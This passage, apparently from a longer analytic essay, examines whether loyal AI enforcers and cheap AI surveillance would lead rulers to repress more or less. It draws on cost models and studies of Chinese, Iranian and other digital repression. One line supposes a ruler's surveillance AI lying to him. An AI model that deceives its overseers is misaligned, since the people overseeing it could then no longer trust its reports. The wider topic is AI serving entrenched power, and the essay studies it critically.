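Now suppose his estimate of the danger falls from 5% to 0.1%, so that he expects to lose 1 if he doesn't repress. He stops if he relies on human police, because repression costs 10, but continues if he has AI enforcers, because it costs only 0.1. He could go on repressing for decades without feeling particularly afraid.

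The ruler can apply the same rule to one person at a time. In the earlier example of a country with a million people, 100 of whom are plotters, suppose he would lose 1,000 for each plotter he missed. A person picked at random has a 0.01% chance of being a plotter, so leaving that person free carries an expected loss of 0.1. If he also lost only 0.1 by locking somebody up, he would be on the borderline of locking up everybody. With a surveillance system that is right 99% of the time, he would leave alone the people it cleared but lock up everyone it flagged, including about 10,000 innocent people.

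Xu Xu's *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2020), a study of Chinese surveillance, lists reasons why stable dictatorships seldom repress people indiscriminately. Doing so can bring sanctions, damage the economy, provoke mass protest and split the elite. Loyal AI enforcers would remove the danger from protest and from a split elite. If AI also did most of the work, imprisoning a worker would barely affect the economy. Sanctions would still matter to a ruler whose power was guaranteed in only one country, but nobody would be left to impose them if the guarantee covered the whole world.

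Dragu and Lupu reach a similar result with a model in which opponents also react to what the government does. The government chooses how much effort to put into stopping an opposition from forming, and opponents choose how much to put into organising one. The government falls if it fails to stop them and they then succeed. In the version closest to AI enforcers, technology divides the resources needed for any given level of repression by *t* and doesn't help the opposition. With the simple functions Dragu and Lupu use as an illustration, the government stops the opposition with probability *t*/(1 + *t*) and falls with probability 1/(1 + *t*)².

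| How many times cheaper repression is | Chance that the government stops the opposition from forming | Opponents' effort, as a share of the maximum | Chance that the government falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 10 | 91% | 9% | 0.8% |
| 100 | 99% | 1% | 0.01% |

In one version of the model, the government represses most when it is safest. In another, technology helps only the opposition, and the government still represses more because it expects more trouble. Anyone who hopes that a secure ruler would relax has to explain why he would give up repression that appears to be working. He could take every quiet year as proof that he needs it.

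Preventing protests could also keep a ruler anxious. *Surveillance of Repression* (Andirin, Neggers and colleagues, 2025) presents a model in which preventive repression makes protest less predictable. A ruler who prevented nearly all protests might be more startled by one he failed to prevent.

### Why he might not need to be brutal

AI might make it easy for a ruler to repress people without violence, by watching them closely enough to stop a plot at the first meeting, keeping weapons and dangerous equipment out of their hands, or blocking the messages they would need to find one another. Dragu and Lupu note that the worst atrocities tend to come after an opposition has mobilised, whereas successful prevention mostly involves surveillance and censorship. Iran in January 2026 fits this pattern, since the mass killing came only after cameras had failed to keep crowds from gathering. Machines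 that stopped people from leaving home would have prevented the gatherings and therefore the killing.

Milder measures also affect whether harsher ones are worth using. Suppose watching somebody costs almost nothing and stops 99% of the harm they would have done. Prison can then prevent only the remaining 1%. If prison costs 0.1 and the possible loss is 1,000, the ruler gains from locking up a person he is already watching only if the chance that the person is a plotter exceeds 0.1/(1,000 × 1%), which is 1%. In this example, AI has made prison a hundred times cheaper but also a hundred times less useful, so the threshold is the same as it was with human police. The two effects cancel exactly only with these numbers, but good surveillance would always weaken the case for prison.

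The ruler's distrust of his AI matters to ordinary people. If he thinks the surveillance would stop only half of the harm, perhaps because the system might be lying to him, the threshold for prison falls from 1% to 0.02%. A ruler who trusted his AI could let a suspect go home under observation, but one who didn't might prefer to have the suspect killed, because he could check the death for himself.

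Killing could also appeal to a ruler who cared only about cost, since a dead suspect never needs watching again. But if watching somebody for a lifetime costs almost nothing, even a very slight reluctance to kill would outweigh the savings, and most people are far more reluctant than that. The rulers to worry about are those who have no such reluctance or who enjoy cruelty, and making repression cheaper wouldn't change their characters.

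The history of secret services gives some support to the idea that knowing more leads to less violence. Xu cites a comparison by Martin Dimitrov and Joseph Sassoon, who found that communist Bulgaria replaced mass repression with surveillance and targeted arrests as its security service collected finer information on individuals. Iraq under Saddam Hussein, their other case, did not make this change. *And the Heat Goes On*, a study of policing, similarly argues that states resort to severe repression when they can't monitor society and neutralise dissent before it breaks out.

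Machines may also do less damage to society than informers. *The Social Costs of Digital vs. In-Person Surveillance* (Xu, 2020) describes a survey experiment with more than 500 students at two Chinese universities. Both kinds of surveillance discouraged people from taking part in civic life, but digital surveillance was less likely to reduce their trust in one another or their belief that the regime was legitimate, because no neighbour had to spy on them. However, in *Knowing Is Disturbing*, another survey experiment in China, telling people about digital control significantly reduced their support for it, especially if they felt that it targeted them personally. A ruler who still needed public support would have a reason to keep the surveillance hidden or limited, but a ruler with loyal AI enforcers might not care.

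### What digital surveillance has done so far

China's Golden Shield Project is one of the best tests of whether better information makes a government gentler. Its first phase linked population databases to identity checks at hotels, internet cafés and stations. If a blacklisted person bought a ticket to Beijing to complain to the central government, the system alerted the local police, who could stop him before he left. About 40 prefectures, the level of government above counties, had finished this phase by 2005 and about 280 finished later, so Xu could compare how the counties in each group changed.

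After 2005, public security spending in the early group rose by about 4% to 12% relative to the others, depending on the method. The second phase added networks of street cameras in pilot counties. Police there detained about 0.1 more political activists per county each year than police elsewhere, which nearly doubled the average of 0.13. Better information led to more repression of selected people, as Xu had predicted. By 2017, the gap between pilot and other counties had disappeared. Xu suggests that the police may already have arrested most of the dissidents, or that people may have learned to hide, but the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

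Officials also did less to keep people content. Spending on welfare and agriculture grew more slowly in the counties with early surveillance, and this shortfall was about 60% larger than the extra spending on security, so a shift of money to security can explain only part of it. Xu argues that a government that can't tell radicals from moderates buys off the moderates with benefits for everyone, and can save that money once it knows whom to arrest.

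Beraja and his colleagues linked unrest to purchases of facial-recognition AI. Unrest could also have led counties both to install the earlier systems Xu studied and to arrest more people, which would weaken Xu's conclusion. Xu tries to address this by comparing counties with similar earlier trends, and he found that past political arrests did not predict which counties became camera pilots. Beraja's result also supports the link between threat and repression, though local officials in China are protecting their careers rather than their lives.

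The strongest evidence against the hope that rulers would use milder means comes from a study of many dictatorships. In *Digital Repression in Autocracies*, Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright (2020) combined experts' ratings of online censorship, monitoring and shutdowns into one index for the years since 2000. A one-unit rise in the index reduced the chance of a protest in a given year by about 4 to 6 percentage points, from a baseline of 58%. But torture and political killing rose along with digital repression. Frantz and colleagues conclude that digital tools help governments find the people they want to hurt. In Egypt, the government broke into dissidents' phones to read their files and track their movements, and by 2019 it had arrested at least 33 opposition figures as a result.

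Experts rated both the digital repression and the violence, so a bad year may have led them to rate both as worse. The governments in the study also faced protests in most years and relied on human police who might change sides, so they had far more to fear from the public than a ruler with loyal AI enforcers would. The finding is therefore mainly evidence against expecting mild rule under partial automation. It also shows that these governments used their new information to supplement violence rather than replace it.

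Xinjiang, in western China, is a worse case. Police there flagged people for investigation using the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, one of the six AI systems that Sania and colleagues studied. From 2017 the authorities held an estimated million or more Uyghurs and other Muslims in camps. Precise surveillance spares innocent people only if the ruler is looking for guilty individuals, and the government treated much of a population as the threat even though it had very detailed information about individuals. Sania and colleagues found that AI systems can make this easier by encoding traits that identify members of vulnerable groups.

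### Control and cruelty

A ruler's control over people could last much longer than his cruelty to them. Control means that he can see what they do and stop them from organising. Cruelty means that they suffer far more than is necessary to keep him in power, and it can happen without bloodshed. From the 1970s, the East German secret police often covertly sabotaged dissidents' careers and friendships to avoid arresting them. An AI system could do the same to thousands of people at once, and many would never know why their careers and friendships had failed.

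The cost argument is mainly a reason to expect lasting control. Once a surveillance system is running, it costs almost nothing to keep, so even a calm ruler might see no reason to switch it off. The argument is a weaker reason to expect mass killing, because a ruler who can already stop a plot gains little by killing the plotters' neighbours. A ruler could still use that control intrusively for reasons other than fear. Iran's government installed AI street cameras to catch women who broke its rules on covering their hair, and even a safe ruler could want such rules for religious reasons.

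Ordinary people might also suffer because the ruler no longer needed them. In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's work, leaders made concessions to people they feared, and in Xu's, officials gave smaller increases in benefits once they could find the troublemakers. If AI had made the ruler enormously rich, feeding and housing everyone might cost him very little, and a moderately kind ruler would probably do it. An unkind one could let people go hungry without arresting anybody, and they would have no way to force him to feed them.
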